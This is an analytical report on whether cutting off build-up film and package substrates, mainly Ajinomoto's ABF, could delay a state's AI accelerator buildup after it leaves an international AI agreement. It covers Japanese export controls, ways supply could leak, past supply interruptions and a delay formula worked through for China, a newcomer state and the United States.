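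Cerebras sells its wafer-scale systems commercially, but in far smaller numbers than Nvidia sells accelerators. To turn an existing accelerator into a wafer-scale one, a state would have to redesign the chip as well as the package, so that the chip worked around the defects that every wafer contains. It would also have to learn to print wiring across the gaps between exposures. Cerebras was founded in 2015 and presented its first processor in 2019. A wafer-scale redesign would therefore probably take at least the two years that Huawei needed for a more ordinary one.

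### Glass cores

A glass core replaces the glass-reinforced resin in the middle of a substrate with a sheet of solid glass, which can match silicon's thermal expansion more closely and stays flatter as packages grow. The factory still has to build up layers of film and copper on both sides, so a state with glass cores would be just as exposed to a film embargo. It would need more film if it used the stiffer core to make larger substrates with more layers. Glass cores would help against an embargo on Nittobo's glass cloth, because they do not contain it.

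No company is known to be making glass-core substrates for accelerators in volume, not even Absolics at its plant in Georgia. Tom's Hardware describes Intel, Samsung and Absolics as exploring the technology in 2026. Intel said in 2023 that it aimed to offer glass substrates in the second half of the decade, and Samsung Electro-Mechanics has talked about mass production in 2027 or later.

AGC said in June 2026 that it was developing a glass core and a build-up film. Nobuyuki Suzuki, who runs its electronics business, thinks the glass core could have the largest market of the company's packaging products and would spread quickly once the industry had a finished product. But his division's target of doubling semiconductor sales by 2030 includes almost nothing from new packaging products, because the company does not yet know which will succeed.

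The Chinese display maker BOE signed a three-year agreement on glass substrates with the American glassmaker Corning in May 2026 and made glass-core packaging a strategic business in July. Also in July, the Chinese company Lens Technology announced a collaboration with Intel on drilling holes through glass for electrical connections. Tom's Hardware reports that none of the Chinese projects has reached mass production.

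TSMC could be the first to use glass cores on a large scale. *NVIDIA’s Feynman AI Chip Poised to Break the CoWoS Size Barrier* (Zafar) reports that the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects TSMC's next packaging method, CoPoS (chip-on-panel-on-substrate), to enter mass production in 2028 with a glass core between layers of ABF. If Kuo is right, the successor to today's largest packages will still need Ajinomoto's film or a rival film that can match it.

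## Export controls and earlier interruptions of supply

To withhold film or substrates, a government needs the legal power to stop its companies from selling them. Japan matters most because Ajinomoto makes its film there, but Japan's export rules in late 2026 do not appear to cover either product.

### Japan's export rules

Japan controls exports under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. According to Hamamoto's *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained* (2026), a guide from a compliance software company, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) applies the act in two ways. One is a list of products that need an export licence whatever the destination.

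Japan has extended its export control list several times since 2023. The 23 types of chip-making equipment it added in July 2023 are for making wafers and their masks, not packages. The May 2025 additions concern quantum computers, the newest generation of chips and the machines that make them. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the February 2026 additions are equipment for making peptides, certain metal powders, and devices containing chips that a customer can reprogram. None of these additions covers build-up film, package substrates, or the laminators and laser drills used in substrate factories. An older, more general entry might still cover a particular machine, but Ajinomoto can probably ship film to China today without a licence.

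The second control, the catch-all, applies to goods not on the list. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the goods may be used for weapons, or if METI sends it an individual notice requiring one. Since October 2025, exporters must also check the buyer and the end use for six categories of unlisted goods, including when they sell to China. METI defines the categories by customs code, and they include machine tools, integrated circuits and inspection equipment. Customs offices usually class a bare substrate as a printed circuit and would treat film as a plastic, so neither seems to fall into the six categories. A laser drill might count as a machine tool.

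Japan also monitors transfers of know-how. A company must report to METI before contracting to transfer certain design or manufacturing technologies to a buyer outside a group of 27 countries. METI then normally decides within 30 days whether to require a licence. These technologies include high-grade copper foil for circuit boards and, since August 2026, film-type solder resist (Hamamoto 2026, *Japan Adds Permanent Magnets, Perovskite Solar Cells and Six More Items*). Build-up film is not among them, although METI chooses technologies that other countries want and in which Japan is indispensable or has an advantage. METI may have seen no need to include it, because Ajinomoto's known film factories are all in Japan. An AI agreement would have to close this gap, since one factory making film under licence in the withdrawing state could undo an embargo on film.

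### What Japan would have to do

Japan could probably add build-up film to its export control list without passing a new law. METI (2025) gives three purposes for Japan's export controls: preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, preventing excessive stocks of conventional weapons, and carrying out treaties and other international agreements. An AI agreement that named film would fit the third purpose, and the cabinet could then amend the order that contains the list.

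Such amendments take months. In 2023 METI opened its rule on chip-making equipment to public comment on 31 March, and the rule took effect 114 days later, on 23 July. Global Trade Alert's *Japan* records a later extension, announced on 8 July 2024 and applied from 8 September. A state could use the waiting period to buy film. If its factories normally received 10% of Ajinomoto's output, two months of ordinary deliveries would bring them 400,000 m², enough for about three million Blackwell-size boards.

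METI could close this window with an individual notice to Ajinomoto. That one notice would cover about 95% of the world's supply, whereas a market with dozens of exporters would need many. But the catch-all is meant for weapons, so METI would have to argue that the state's AI programme had military uses. Parties to an agreement could avoid both the window and the need for this argument by having Japan list film when the agreement took effect. Japan already lets exporters use bulk licences, which involve less paperwork, to send the equipment it listed in 2023 to 42 countries and regions, including Taiwan. The same arrangement for film would let ordinary trade continue, and Japan could end bulk licences for any of those countries that withdrew from the agreement.

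### The other supplier governments

Japan could also do serious damage, at least to the United States, by withholding finished substrates. Japan supplies about 75% of the ABF substrates the American chip industry uses, according to an October 2026 report by the US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and the consultancy McKinsey, as cited in *美 반도체 업계, AI 기판 日 의존 경계…삼성전기·LG이노텍 기회* (이, 2026). People in the Korean industry put Ibiden's share of FC-BGA substrates for AI at 70 to 80%. That seems high, since Nvidia also buys from Unimicron, Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics.

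American companies would respond to a Japanese embargo by bidding for Taiwanese and Korean boards. The SIA report recommends spreading purchases among allies and identifies ABF substrates as a product in which investment could create American capacity in the short term. If the United States followed that advice, an embargo on boards would hurt the country less each year.

The United States could also restrict substrates made abroad. Its foreign direct product rule applies US export controls to some foreign goods made with American technology or machines, and in 2020 the United States used it to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips. Substrate factories in Asia use drills, plating chemicals and inspection machines from American companies such as MKS and KLA, so a similar rule could cover their products. Substrates made for Huawei may already fall under the 2020 rule. The American control list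 has entries for advanced chips, high-bandwidth memory and fab equipment, but none is known to name build-up film or package substrates.

Taiwan and South Korea largely follow the export control lists that groups of exporting countries agree on, so their own lists probably leave out film and boards too. Either government could act alone, as Japan did in 2023 when it listed chip equipment. Since June 2025 Taiwanese companies have needed approval to sell to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. This rule depends on the buyer rather than the product, so a packaging company that is not on Taiwan's list could still order boards for Huawei's chips.

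Austria could put boards on a national export control list under European Union rules, as the Netherlands did with lithography machines in 2023. That would cover exports from AT&S's Austrian factories but not from its plants in Malaysia and China.

### How supply could leak

Some film would already be inside the withdrawing state when the embargo began. If its factories took 10% of Ajinomoto's output and kept one month's supply, they would hold 200,000 m². That is enough for about 1.5 million Blackwell-size boards, or about 120,000 accelerators at the earlier upper limit, which allows for all the other chips in an AI cluster. Not all of it would be the best grade. The factories would also have half-built panels and finished boards, but most of these would probably be for other products.

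Foreign-owned plants in China are another source of supply, and they include more than the substrate factories in Chongqing and Kunshan. Sumitomo Bakelite, a Japanese resin maker, is expanding its plants in Singapore and in Suzhou, near Shanghai, according to *Химкорпорация Sumitomo Bakelite удвоит выпуск упаковочных материалов для чипов* (2026). The company plans to double its output of mould underfill, which fills the gap between chip and substrate, and triple its output of moulding granules for packages with several dies. The Suzhou lines are due to start in fiscal 2030. Japan could forbid the parent company to send more ingredients to Suzhou, but it could not take back the machines or stock already there. The plan also shows that a Japanese supplier was willing to add packaging capacity in China in a year when the two governments were in a trade dispute.

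Film could also reach the state through a substrate maker in a third country. Suppose a company that receives a fifth of Ajinomoto's film, or 4.8 million m² a year, tells inspectors that 78% of its boards are good when the true figure is 80%. It would appear to need 2.5% more film than it uses, leaving 120,000 m² a year to sell, enough for more than 900,000 Blackwell-size boards. Outsiders cannot easily catch such a small lie, because makers keep their yields secret. Inspectors could ask the company to keep its defective boards, which still contain the film, and compare them with the reported losses.

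Japan has some power to act against resale of the film. Since October 2025, METI has been able to send exporters individual notices about shipments to Japan's most trusted partners, a change aimed at goods rerouted through those countries. METI would still need to know which customer was reselling the film.

An embargo on build-up film and substrates does not cover finished accelerators, whether the state brought them into the country before it withdrew or smugglers bring them in later. A state with its own dies could also have a packaging company in a third country mount them on substrates bought in the company's own name. The substrate maker would see an unfamiliar pad layout but might not know who had designed the chip. The parties would therefore also have to control packaging services and finished accelerators.

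### Retaliation

A state under embargo can withhold goods in return, as China recently did to Japan. In November 2025 the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, spoke about how Japan might respond to a crisis over Taiwan, and in January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to military-linked buyers in Japan. Mondaq, a legal news site, contrasts this ban with China's earlier restrictions on single materials such as gallium. One of the laws behind the ban is the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which China can use against measures it considers discriminatory, probably including an embargo on film.

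China's Ministry of Commerce later put Japanese organisations on a control list and a watch list. Civilian trade is supposed to continue, according to the consultancy APA Engineering, but civilian buyers appear to have been affected too. Chinese exports of restricted rare earths to Japan fell by about 51% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. Japan imported only 13 tonnes of dysprosium, a metal that helps magnets work at high temperatures, 82% less than two years earlier (Tom's Hardware, citing Nikkei Asia and TrendForce). The dysprosium figure overstates the effect of the January ban, because China had already begun requiring licences for exports of the metal to all countries in April 2025.

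Ajinomoto's film consists mostly of resin and silica, so a rare-earth embargo would hardly affect the company. The embargo would hurt Japanese car and motor makers, who gain nothing from an AI agreement and could press their government to give in. Unless other members of the agreement offered Japan shared stocks or replacement supplies, it would bear most of the losses for an agreement that benefits all of them.

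China also has some leverage over circuit-board production. Guangdong Dtech made about 30% of the world's circuit-board drill bits in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s AI hardware push is moving beyond GPUs to the PCBs*. HSBC forecasts that the supply of bits will fall 24% short of demand in 2027 even with more production. A bit may wear out after fewer than 200 holes in the materials used for AI servers, compared with about 2,000 in older materials. China could slow server production in other countries by withholding these bits from export. The threat would be weaker if an agreement already limited how many AI servers those countries could build.

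If the United States were the withdrawing state, retaliation might not need a trade measure. Japan, Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, and their substrate makers rely on American customers. So their governments would find it much harder to embargo the United States than to embargo China, even though the United States would be more exposed to an embargo on finished boards.

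### Five earlier interruptions

The supply of chip materials has been interrupted or restricted several times. The figures for 1993, 2011 and 2019 in the table are approximate.

| Case | Cause | Supply affected | Time to recovery or substitute | Effect on chip production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumitomo Chemical, 1993 | Explosion and fire | About 60% of the world's epoxy resin for sealing chips | About half a year or less | Memory prices jumped, little output lost |
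| BT resin, 2011 | Earthquake | About half the world's BT resin | One to three months | Mostly covered by stocks |
| Japan's controls on South Korea, 2019 | Deliberate licensing rule | About 90% of Korean imports of two materials and over 40% of a third | First licences after about a month, substitutes for one material within months | No reported halt |
| ABF substrates, 2021–22 | Demand grew faster than capacity | None lost | About two years | Long waits, lower sales of some chips |
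| Ajinomoto and mainland China, 2026 | Reported reallocation of scarce film | 30% of deliveries to some customers | Unknown | None reported |

### The fire of 1993 and the earthquake of 2011

On 4 July 1993 an explosion and fire destroyed part of Sumitomo Chemical's plant in Niihama, in western Japan. The plant made a high-purity epoxy resin for the black moulding compound that encloses most chips. As with build-up film, one Japanese company dominated the market for a cheap material that its customers could not easily replace. Traders bid up the price of memory chips within days, long before a chip factory could have run out of resin. Chip makers then used their stocks of it while rival resin makers increased production and Sumitomo restored its own.

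The earthquake of 11 March 2011 stopped a Mitsubishi Gas Chemical plant in Fukushima Prefecture that supplied about half of the world's BT resin. The buildings survived well enough for the company to restart part of its output in April and approach normal levels over the following weeks. Substrate makers and packaging companies had perhaps a month or two of material, so production resumed at about the time their stocks would have run out.

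After the earthquake the company opened a second plant in Thailand, but Japanese firms continued to dominate the market. Customers had little reason to spend years qualifying a new supplier after an interruption of a few weeks.

Both accidents are poor guides to the effects of an embargo, because the supplier wanted to sell again and its customers and rivals wanted to help. They do show that stocks along the supply chain can cover a gap of one to three months, and they suggest that Ajinomoto would keep most of its market share if an embargo were lifted after a few months.

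### Japan's controls on South Korea

Japan's 2019 export controls are the closest case to a deliberate refusal to supply. On 1 July Japan announced that, from 4 July, exporters would need an individual licence for each contract to send three materials to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresist for extreme-ultraviolet lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, a plastic used in displays. Japan cited weaknesses in South Korea's handling of sensitive goods, while the Korean government saw the controls as retaliation for court rulings about forced labour during the Second World War.

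Japan could restrict exports of fluorinated polyimide, photoresist and hydrogen fluoride to South Korea within three days in 2019 because all three were already on its control list. It only had to replace bulk licences with individual ones. Restricting build-up film would take months because Japan would have to add it to the list first, unless the trade ministry (METI) used its power to notify exporters that they need a licence.

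The rule allowed exports with METI's approval. METI had up to 90 days to consider each application but approved the first shipment of photoresist in about a month. Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell to almost nothing in August 2019, yet Samsung and SK Hynix, the two large Korean chipmakers, reported no halt in production. Both had stocks and looked for other sources. Samsung reportedly got around the rule by buying photoresist from a Belgian plant partly owned by its Japanese supplier JSR.

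Hydrogen fluoride proved easiest to replace. Korean companies such as Soulbrain already made it, and chipmakers began using more domestic acid within months. By 2020 Japan's share of Korean hydrogen fluoride imports had fallen by more than half. But chipmakers still relied mainly on Japanese photoresist for extreme-ultraviolet lithography. Hydrogen fluoride is a single compound that a supplier must purify, whereas photoresist is a mixture that the supplier tunes to each customer's process. Build-up film is more like photoresist, so it would probably be harder to replace than hydrogen fluoride was.

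Japan withdrew the controls in March 2023, after three years and eight months. By then the Korean government had spent heavily on domestic materials, and Japanese hydrogen fluoride makers had lost part of their best export market. The controls therefore weakened Japan's hold on hydrogen fluoride, one of the three materials, whereas the much larger physical loss of supply in 2011 did not weaken its hold on BT resin.

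South Korea gained time because Japan kept granting export licences. Huawei had no such relief after 2020, so its two-year redesign is a closer parallel to the refusal of supply considered here, though developing a new chip is a larger task than developing a new film.

### The ABF substrate shortage of 2021–22

Demand for substrates outgrew supply in 2021, though nobody withheld them and the factories kept running. Wu and Mochizuki reported in *Shares of this obscure chip component supplier have surged by over 1200%* (2021) that working from home during the pandemic had raised demand for PCs and cloud services, on top of the growth from 5G networks. Substrate makers had lost money in earlier slumps and were slow to invest. Citigroup expected supply to grow 16% a year through 2024 and demand to grow 18 to 19%. If supply and demand had started equal, demand would have been only 5 to 8% higher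 after three years.

Small supply shortfalls can cause long waits when customers have no alternative. Broadcom reportedly told customers that the wait for its main router chips would grow from 63 weeks to 70 because of substrates. Intel warned in July 2021 that revenue from PC chips would fall in the next quarter, partly because of substrate shortages. AMD paid for substrate lines dedicated to its products. Automotive chip suppliers had less bargaining power than Intel and struggled to get priority.

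Nan Ya PCB forecast that the shortage would end in 2023, while people familiar with the matter told Wu and Mochizuki that it would end in 2025 at the earliest. Demand for PCs weakened in 2022 and the shortage faded, so weaker demand did more to end it than new factories did. A state racing to build compute could not expect its own demand to fall, but it could order cuts in other uses. It would decide which products got the remaining boards, as suppliers did in 2021, and would presumably put accelerators first.

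The shortage is useful evidence of how long it takes to add capacity, because money and high prices could not end it within a year. It is less useful for judging the effects of an embargo on film, because substrate makers could still buy film throughout the shortage.

### The reported cut to mainland China

In August 2026 the Chinese outlet JW Insights, citing unnamed people in the supply chain, reported that Ajinomoto had told mainland customers it would cut their film supply by 30%. 聯合新聞網 reported more cautiously that Ajinomoto had told some mainland customers supply might shrink by about 30%, and noted that the company had not confirmed the size of the cut. Tom's Hardware describes the 2026 price increase as confirmed and the cut as unconfirmed. As of early December, Ajinomoto appears not to have publicly confirmed or denied the cut.

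All the accounts attribute the cut to limited capacity. Ajinomoto reportedly favoured Japanese customers and the main overseas makers of substrates for Nvidia, AMD and Intel. If capacity was the cause, the company was short of film within about two months of its president saying in June that it could meet demand until 2030. He may have meant demand from the customers it puts first, or the report may be exaggerated. No account offers evidence that the Japanese government was involved, although the cut could look like retaliation because it came eight months after China restricted exports to Japan.

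Even if the report is accurate, the cut is small compared with an embargo. Ajinomoto does not publish its sales to mainland China, but if customers there took 10% of its output, a 30% cut to all of them would remove 3% of world supply and leave them about 1.7 million m² of film a year. That is at least eight times what all of Huawei's Ascend boards for 2026 would need, and China could give those boards priority over PCs and other products.

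The cut would still give Chinese substrate makers a reason to finish testing domestic films they have had for years. 聯合新聞網 expects Taiwan's WaferChem, which was shipping only small amounts, to win orders too. When Shennan Circuits and Fastprint approve a second film for large boards, and the yields they then reach, would be the first direct evidence of how fast factories replace Ajinomoto's film when supply is short.

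## How long a cut-off would delay an AI buildup

Five quantities determine the delay. N is the number of accelerators the state wants, and S is the number that its stocks of film and finished boards can cover. T is the number of months from the cut-off until its factories deliver the first acceptable replacement substrate, and r is how many they deliver each month after that. R is the month in which the wafers, memory, assembly lines, buildings and power for all N accelerators are ready. If S is smaller than N,

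delay = max(0, T + (N − S)/r − R)

If the stocks cover every accelerator, the delay is zero. Otherwise, the factories need (N − S)/r months to make the missing boards, so the last board arrives in month T + (N − S)/r. The formula subtracts R because late boards delay the buildup only if everything else is ready before they arrive.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the state wants 1,000,000 accelerators, has stocks for 200,000 and can make 100,000 boards a month. The missing 800,000 boards would take eight months to make. These values are illustrative, but the monthly output is close to that of Huawei, which shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, about 95,000 a month, according to an IDC report cited in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*.

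| T | R | Calculation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 18 months | 12 + 8 − 18 | 2 months |
| 30 months | 18 months | 30 + 8 − 18 | 20 months |
| 30 months | 30 months | 30 + 8 − 30 | 8 months |

The next table starts from the 20-month delay and halves or doubles one variable at a time.

| Variable | Delay if halved | Delay if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| T (30 months) | 5 | 50 |
| R (18 months) | 29 | 2 |
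| N (1,000,000) | 15 | 30 |
| r (100,000 a month) | 28 | 16 |
| S (200,000) | 21 | 18 |

T matters most, followed by R. Stocks hardly matter until they cover the whole fleet, at which point the delay disappears.

That jump occurs because the formula measures when the last accelerator is ready. In the 20-month case, the average accelerator is only 12.8 months late, because the first 200,000 are on time and the rest arrive over eight months. In the 2-month case, the average delay is about six days, because 800,000 boards are ready by month 18. A state that can start training with part of its fleet loses much less time than the formula implies.

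Assuming constant output after month T is too optimistic. If output rose steadily from zero to 100,000 boards a month over a year and then stayed there, making the 800,000 boards would take 14 months instead of eight.

When the data centre is the last item to finish, R is the time until it is finished minus the time boards need for packaging, server assembly and installation. Those steps took four months in the earlier example, so a data centre that takes 12 months gives an R of 8.

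### When everything else would be ready

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of R that covers all the inputs. Estimates exist for some of them, mostly for China.

Data centre buildings and power look quick to set up. The fastest data centre took about four months to build, and SemiAnalysis argues that China could switch large substations at aluminium smelters to powering data centres in under six months with little effect on national aluminium production.

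Wafers are not the main problem either. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would stop limiting Ascend production by the end of 2025. It estimated that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, and that Ascend would need at most 20,000 of them. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of the size used in the Ascend 910C. If 40% of them work, a million two-die accelerators need about 62,500 wafers, or about three months of output at 20,000 a month. If wafers take another three months to pass through the fab, the dies would be ready in about half a year.

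High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes longer to replace. Epoch AI calls it the key bottleneck in Huawei's production. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips it expects Huawei to make in 2026, only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will depend on smuggled HBM or a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out during the year.

Future supply depends mainly on ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker. In Epoch AI's model, CXMT starts 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 55,000 a month at the end of 2027, and it takes five months to get from starting a wafer to finishing an accelerator. If Huawei's output grows in proportion, Chinese HBM would support roughly 800,000 Ascend 950DTs, the version of the Ascend 950 that uses HBM, in 2027. At that rate, a state that withdrew at the end of 2026 would finish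 its millionth accelerator after about 15 months. Mounting and testing take about two of those months, so R would be about 13.

Huawei could go faster by also making the 950PR, which uses the slower memory. At the 2026 rate of 62,500 a month, the 950PR would bring the total to a million in about eight months, for an R of about 6. But Huawei designed it for the part of inference in which the model reads the user's input, and it has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C, so a fleet made up half of 950PRs would be a poor choice for training.

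Other evidence points to a later date. In October, sources told Reuters that only 20 to 30% of CXMT's newest HBM was usable, compared with about 70% at the Korean market leader, SK Hynix, according to CNews. CXMT still planned to begin limited production within two months. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November. If the ramp were almost a year late, R would be about 24.

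Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, were more optimistic in February. Their best guess was that Chinese makers could produce 7 million HBM dies in 2026, enough for about 600,000 accelerators comparable to Nvidia's H100. They assume eight stacks per accelerator and a 70% packaging yield, so the calculation works only if the 7 million are complete stacks, not dies. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 accelerators, at four stacks each, requires about a million stacks. Grunewald and Akula call their estimate highly uncertain, and the yields reported in October make Epoch AI's lower figure more credible.

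Prices also suggest that memory is the tighter limit. Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,000), according to a Reuters report relayed in China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Huawei has also told some customers to find their own HBM, according to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). There seem to be no reports of Huawei asking customers to do the same for substrates.

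These forecasts describe a world without an AI agreement. If an agreement had capped chip production for several years, CXMT would probably have expanded its HBM lines more slowly, and a state that withdrew would wait longer for memory. Substrates would then be less likely to delay the buildup.

### A state with substrate factories but no qualified film

China comes closest to this position, although its factories are already testing domestic films. T, the time needed to get to a usable board, depends on how far those tests have come. A factory that has already tuned its process needs about three months. One starting from scratch on an emergency schedule needs six, or nine if a run of full boards fails. Ordinary qualification takes one to three years, so the table uses 24 months as the slow case.

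One month's film at the share assumed earlier would cover between 120,000 accelerators and 1.5 million boards. If the film keeps for only six months, a factory making 100,000 boards a month could use at most 600,000 boards' worth before it expired. The table shows the delay in months for a million accelerators, using a cautious S of 200,000 and an r of 100,000.

| | R = 6 (slower memory included) | R = 13 (CXMT on schedule) | R = 24 (CXMT almost a year late) |
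|---|---|---|---|
| T = 3 (process already tuned) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 9 (emergency schedule, one failed run) | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| T = 24 (ordinary qualification) | 26 | 19 | 8 |

The top two rows seem to fit China best, because two of its substrate makers have tested Huazheng's film and an embargo would make them hurry. Under those assumptions, the delay is between zero and 11 months, and four months or less if the state insists on HBM.

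A poor yield could change this. If the new film halved output to 50,000 boards a month, the last board would arrive eight months later, and the four-month delay in the middle of the table would become 12 months. The yield of large boards made with Chinese film is therefore one of the most useful figures for outsiders to find, but the companies do not publish it.

To match the raw computing power of a million Nvidia B300s, a state would need 6.75 million Ascend 950DTs, which would lengthen both the wait for memory and the time needed to produce boards.

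Working around the memory shortage might also make the state more dependent on substrates. Epoch AI infers from a purported photograph that the 950PR's memory sits too far from the processor dies to be HBM. If that memory connects through the organic substrate instead of an interposer, the substrate has to carry more high-speed signals, and a worse build-up film would do more harm.

### A state with neither substrate factories nor film

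For a state without substrate factories, T is the time it takes to build one. Even Ibiden needed 34 months from the start of construction to first mass production, and it faced no embargo on machines.

Such a state usually lacks the rest of the chip industry too. New fabs take three to five years to build, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). Suppose the state has no stocks of boards and starts building fabs and a substrate factory at the same time. If it needs 49 months to make its first boards, the full span of Ibiden's project, and then makes 50,000 a month, it will finish its millionth board in month 69. If the fabs deliver the last dies in month 60, waiting for boards delays the fleet by nine months.

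A substrate cut-off would probably not add even that delay, because a newcomer under an embargo would almost certainly have substrates ready before high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CXMT was founded in 2016 and was still struggling with HBM yields ten years later, despite a large home market and imported equipment. A newcomer under an embargo would be unlikely to do much better.

An embargo on finished accelerators therefore does nearly all the work against this kind of state.

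### A state whose allies supply both

A cut-off could delay a buildup in the United States because it buys its boards from Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The length of the delay would depend on how many of those countries stopped selling, and there would be no delay if none did.

If only Japan stopped supplying substrates, the other countries could support about 120,000 accelerators a month. This assumes that Nvidia would otherwise sell 5.9 million in 2026, or about 490,000 a month, as Epoch AI expects, and that Japan's 75% share of the ABF substrates American chip companies use also holds for accelerators. A fleet of a million, with stocks for 200,000, would get its last board in less than seven months. That is before month 8, the R for a 12-month data centre, so the fleet would be on time. A fleet of three million with the same stocks and R would be about 15 months late.

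These figures hold only if one project gets every available board, buyers of server processors and network chips go without, and Japan lets factories in Taiwan and South Korea use its film for American orders.

A complete cut-off would delay a fleet of a million accelerators by about three years if the United States had one month of stocks, enough for 490,000 accelerators, and could open its own factory in 34 months and make 50,000 boards a month there. 이 reports that the US chip industry considers it unrealistic to make all its materials and equipment at home. Samsung Electro-Mechanics, an obvious candidate to build an American plant, has no known plans to do so.

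Allies willing to embargo substrates would presumably withhold other things too. SK Hynix and Samsung had 83% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in CNews. The American company Micron had most of the rest, but it makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to TSMC's advanced packaging at a comparable scale or yield. If memory and packaging were cut off too, R would rise by years and the substrate embargo would add less. The United States would still have the millions of accelerators it had already bought.

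### The case that denial buys a year or more

The argument for a long delay starts from the solid premise that Ajinomoto has about 95% of the build-up film market and is located in one country. Brokers would also find little spare film, because Ajinomoto has begun to ration limited supplies by priority, according to Song (2026), a reporter at the Korean news outlet Edaily. But the monopoly causes a long delay only if rival films are not good enough.

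The case for a long delay also assumes that replacement film would be slow to qualify, which is its weakest assumption if the state has factories. Qualification usually takes one to three years, but a government could cut out the queueing and waiting for customers that take up much of that time. Digital Today's report that no material could immediately replace high-performance film is true in a commercial market. Huazheng's film has spent four years in validation, which could mean that it has a serious problem or that nobody was in a hurry.

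Full factories are a strong reason to expect a delay if a state has to buy its boards. Taiwanese industry sources expect a seller's market until 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *ABF 載板長期結構性供不應求 台廠搶先擴日廠 Ibiden 也加碼大擴產*. Full factories matter much less if the state owns them, because it can take production lines away from other customers.

The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that nothing else takes longer. With S at 200,000 and r at 100,000, a delay of a year requires T to be at least four months longer than R. T must therefore be at least 10 months if the state can use slower memory (R is 6 months), 17 months if it waits for CXMT's HBM (R is 13), and 28 months if CXMT runs late (R is 24). A T of 17 months would mean that the emergency schedule had failed several times. If low yield held output to 50,000 boards a month, each threshold would fall by eight months, which would strengthen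 the case for denial.

### The case that denial buys little

By film area, a million Blackwell-size boards need about two days of Ajinomoto's output, and the cluster's other chips raise that to about 25 days at most. A modest stock or a small leak of film could therefore raise S to N and remove the delay entirely for a state with factories that can turn film into boards. Neither would help a state without such factories.

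Diverting production lines from PC boards to accelerator boards would raise r. Making a usable Blackwell-size board takes about as much line time as making ten PC boards, so making 100,000 a month would use the line time of 12 million PC boards a year, or about 5% of the world's PC market. Diverting that much capacity seems possible for a country with China's substrate industry, though nobody has published how many suitable lines it has.

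If the state tolerates failures, it can skip most of the testing, which shortens T but increases N. To have a million working accelerators after two years, it would have to build 1.11 million if 5% failed each year, or 1.23 million if 10% did. Making the extra boards would take one to two and a half months at 100,000 a month. The extra memory is a bigger problem for China, because every failed package also wastes HBM, its scarcest input.

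A state can also redesign the package to be smaller, but it would still need film, so this is mainly a fallback if the film has too many defects for large substrates.

The strongest reason to expect little delay for China in 2027 is that other inputs limit production more than film does. If memory for a million accelerators does not arrive until month 13, a state that had tuned its process for another film could lose Ajinomoto's without any delay. The memory constraint will ease. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. If CXMT reaches 100,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2028, memory for a million accelerators like today's might take only four or five months. Grunewald and Akula give one reason to doubt that schedule, citing an analysis that CXMT probably has enough equipment to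 expand HBM production through 2026 or 2027 but will run into obstacles after that.

By 2028, China's substrate makers will also have had two more years to approve a second film. If T had fallen to zero and R to four months by then, the same stocks would still leave a delay of about four months, all from the time needed to make the boards. The delay from an embargo that year would therefore depend more on China's board output than on its film.

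The case for a long delay needs more evidence than the case for a short one because it depends on several conditions holding at once. A cut-off delays the buildup by a year only if the replacement is slow or has poor yield, stocks are small, and memory and everything else are ready early. The delay is short if the state has enough film in stock or if memory arrives late. Redesign, diverted lines and tolerance of failures only shorten the delay by months.

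### If the state prepared before withdrawing

China's stockpiling of HBM is a good precedent for how buyers could prepare for a cut-off. The United States signalled for about nine months in 2024 that it would restrict HBM sales to China, then left a month between announcing the rule and applying it. Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung during those nine months, and Chinese companies bought another 7 million in the final month, according to Grunewald and Akula. Together these were enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates that the stockpile will last until some time in 2026, so about ten months of warning let Chinese companies stockpile enough for roughly two years of restrictions.

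Film would be much cheaper to stockpile than high-bandwidth memory. The 7 million memory stacks were probably worth more than $1 billion, or over $1,100 for each eight-stack accelerator, while the film for a Blackwell-size board costs about $4. The main obstacle to stockpiling film is its short shelf life.

Preparation changes T as well as S. A state that approved a domestic film for accelerator boards while it was still a party would have a T of zero, apart from the weeks needed to switch its lines. If it also made boards from its last six months of Ajinomoto's film, S could reach 600,000. The remaining 400,000 would take four months at 100,000 a month, and the delay would be zero even if R were 6.

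A state without substrate factories would have to stockpile substrates or build a factory while it was still a party to the agreement. A million substrates is about two months of Nvidia's purchases, so an order that size would be hard to hide. Scher and colleagues worry about a country that joins the agreement, builds up a chip supply chain and then leaves, so they propose stricter limits on chip-making equipment than on chips, which last only a few years. The same reasoning applies to substrate production lines, whose machines last a decade or more.

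Stockpiling HBM but not substrates would make the state more vulnerable to an embargo on film. R would fall from 13 months to about 6, the time needed for wafers. With T at 9 months and stocks of film for 200,000 accelerators, the delay would rise from 4 months to 11. The state would still finish sooner than if it had not stockpiled memory, but it would lack the substrates to mount that memory on.
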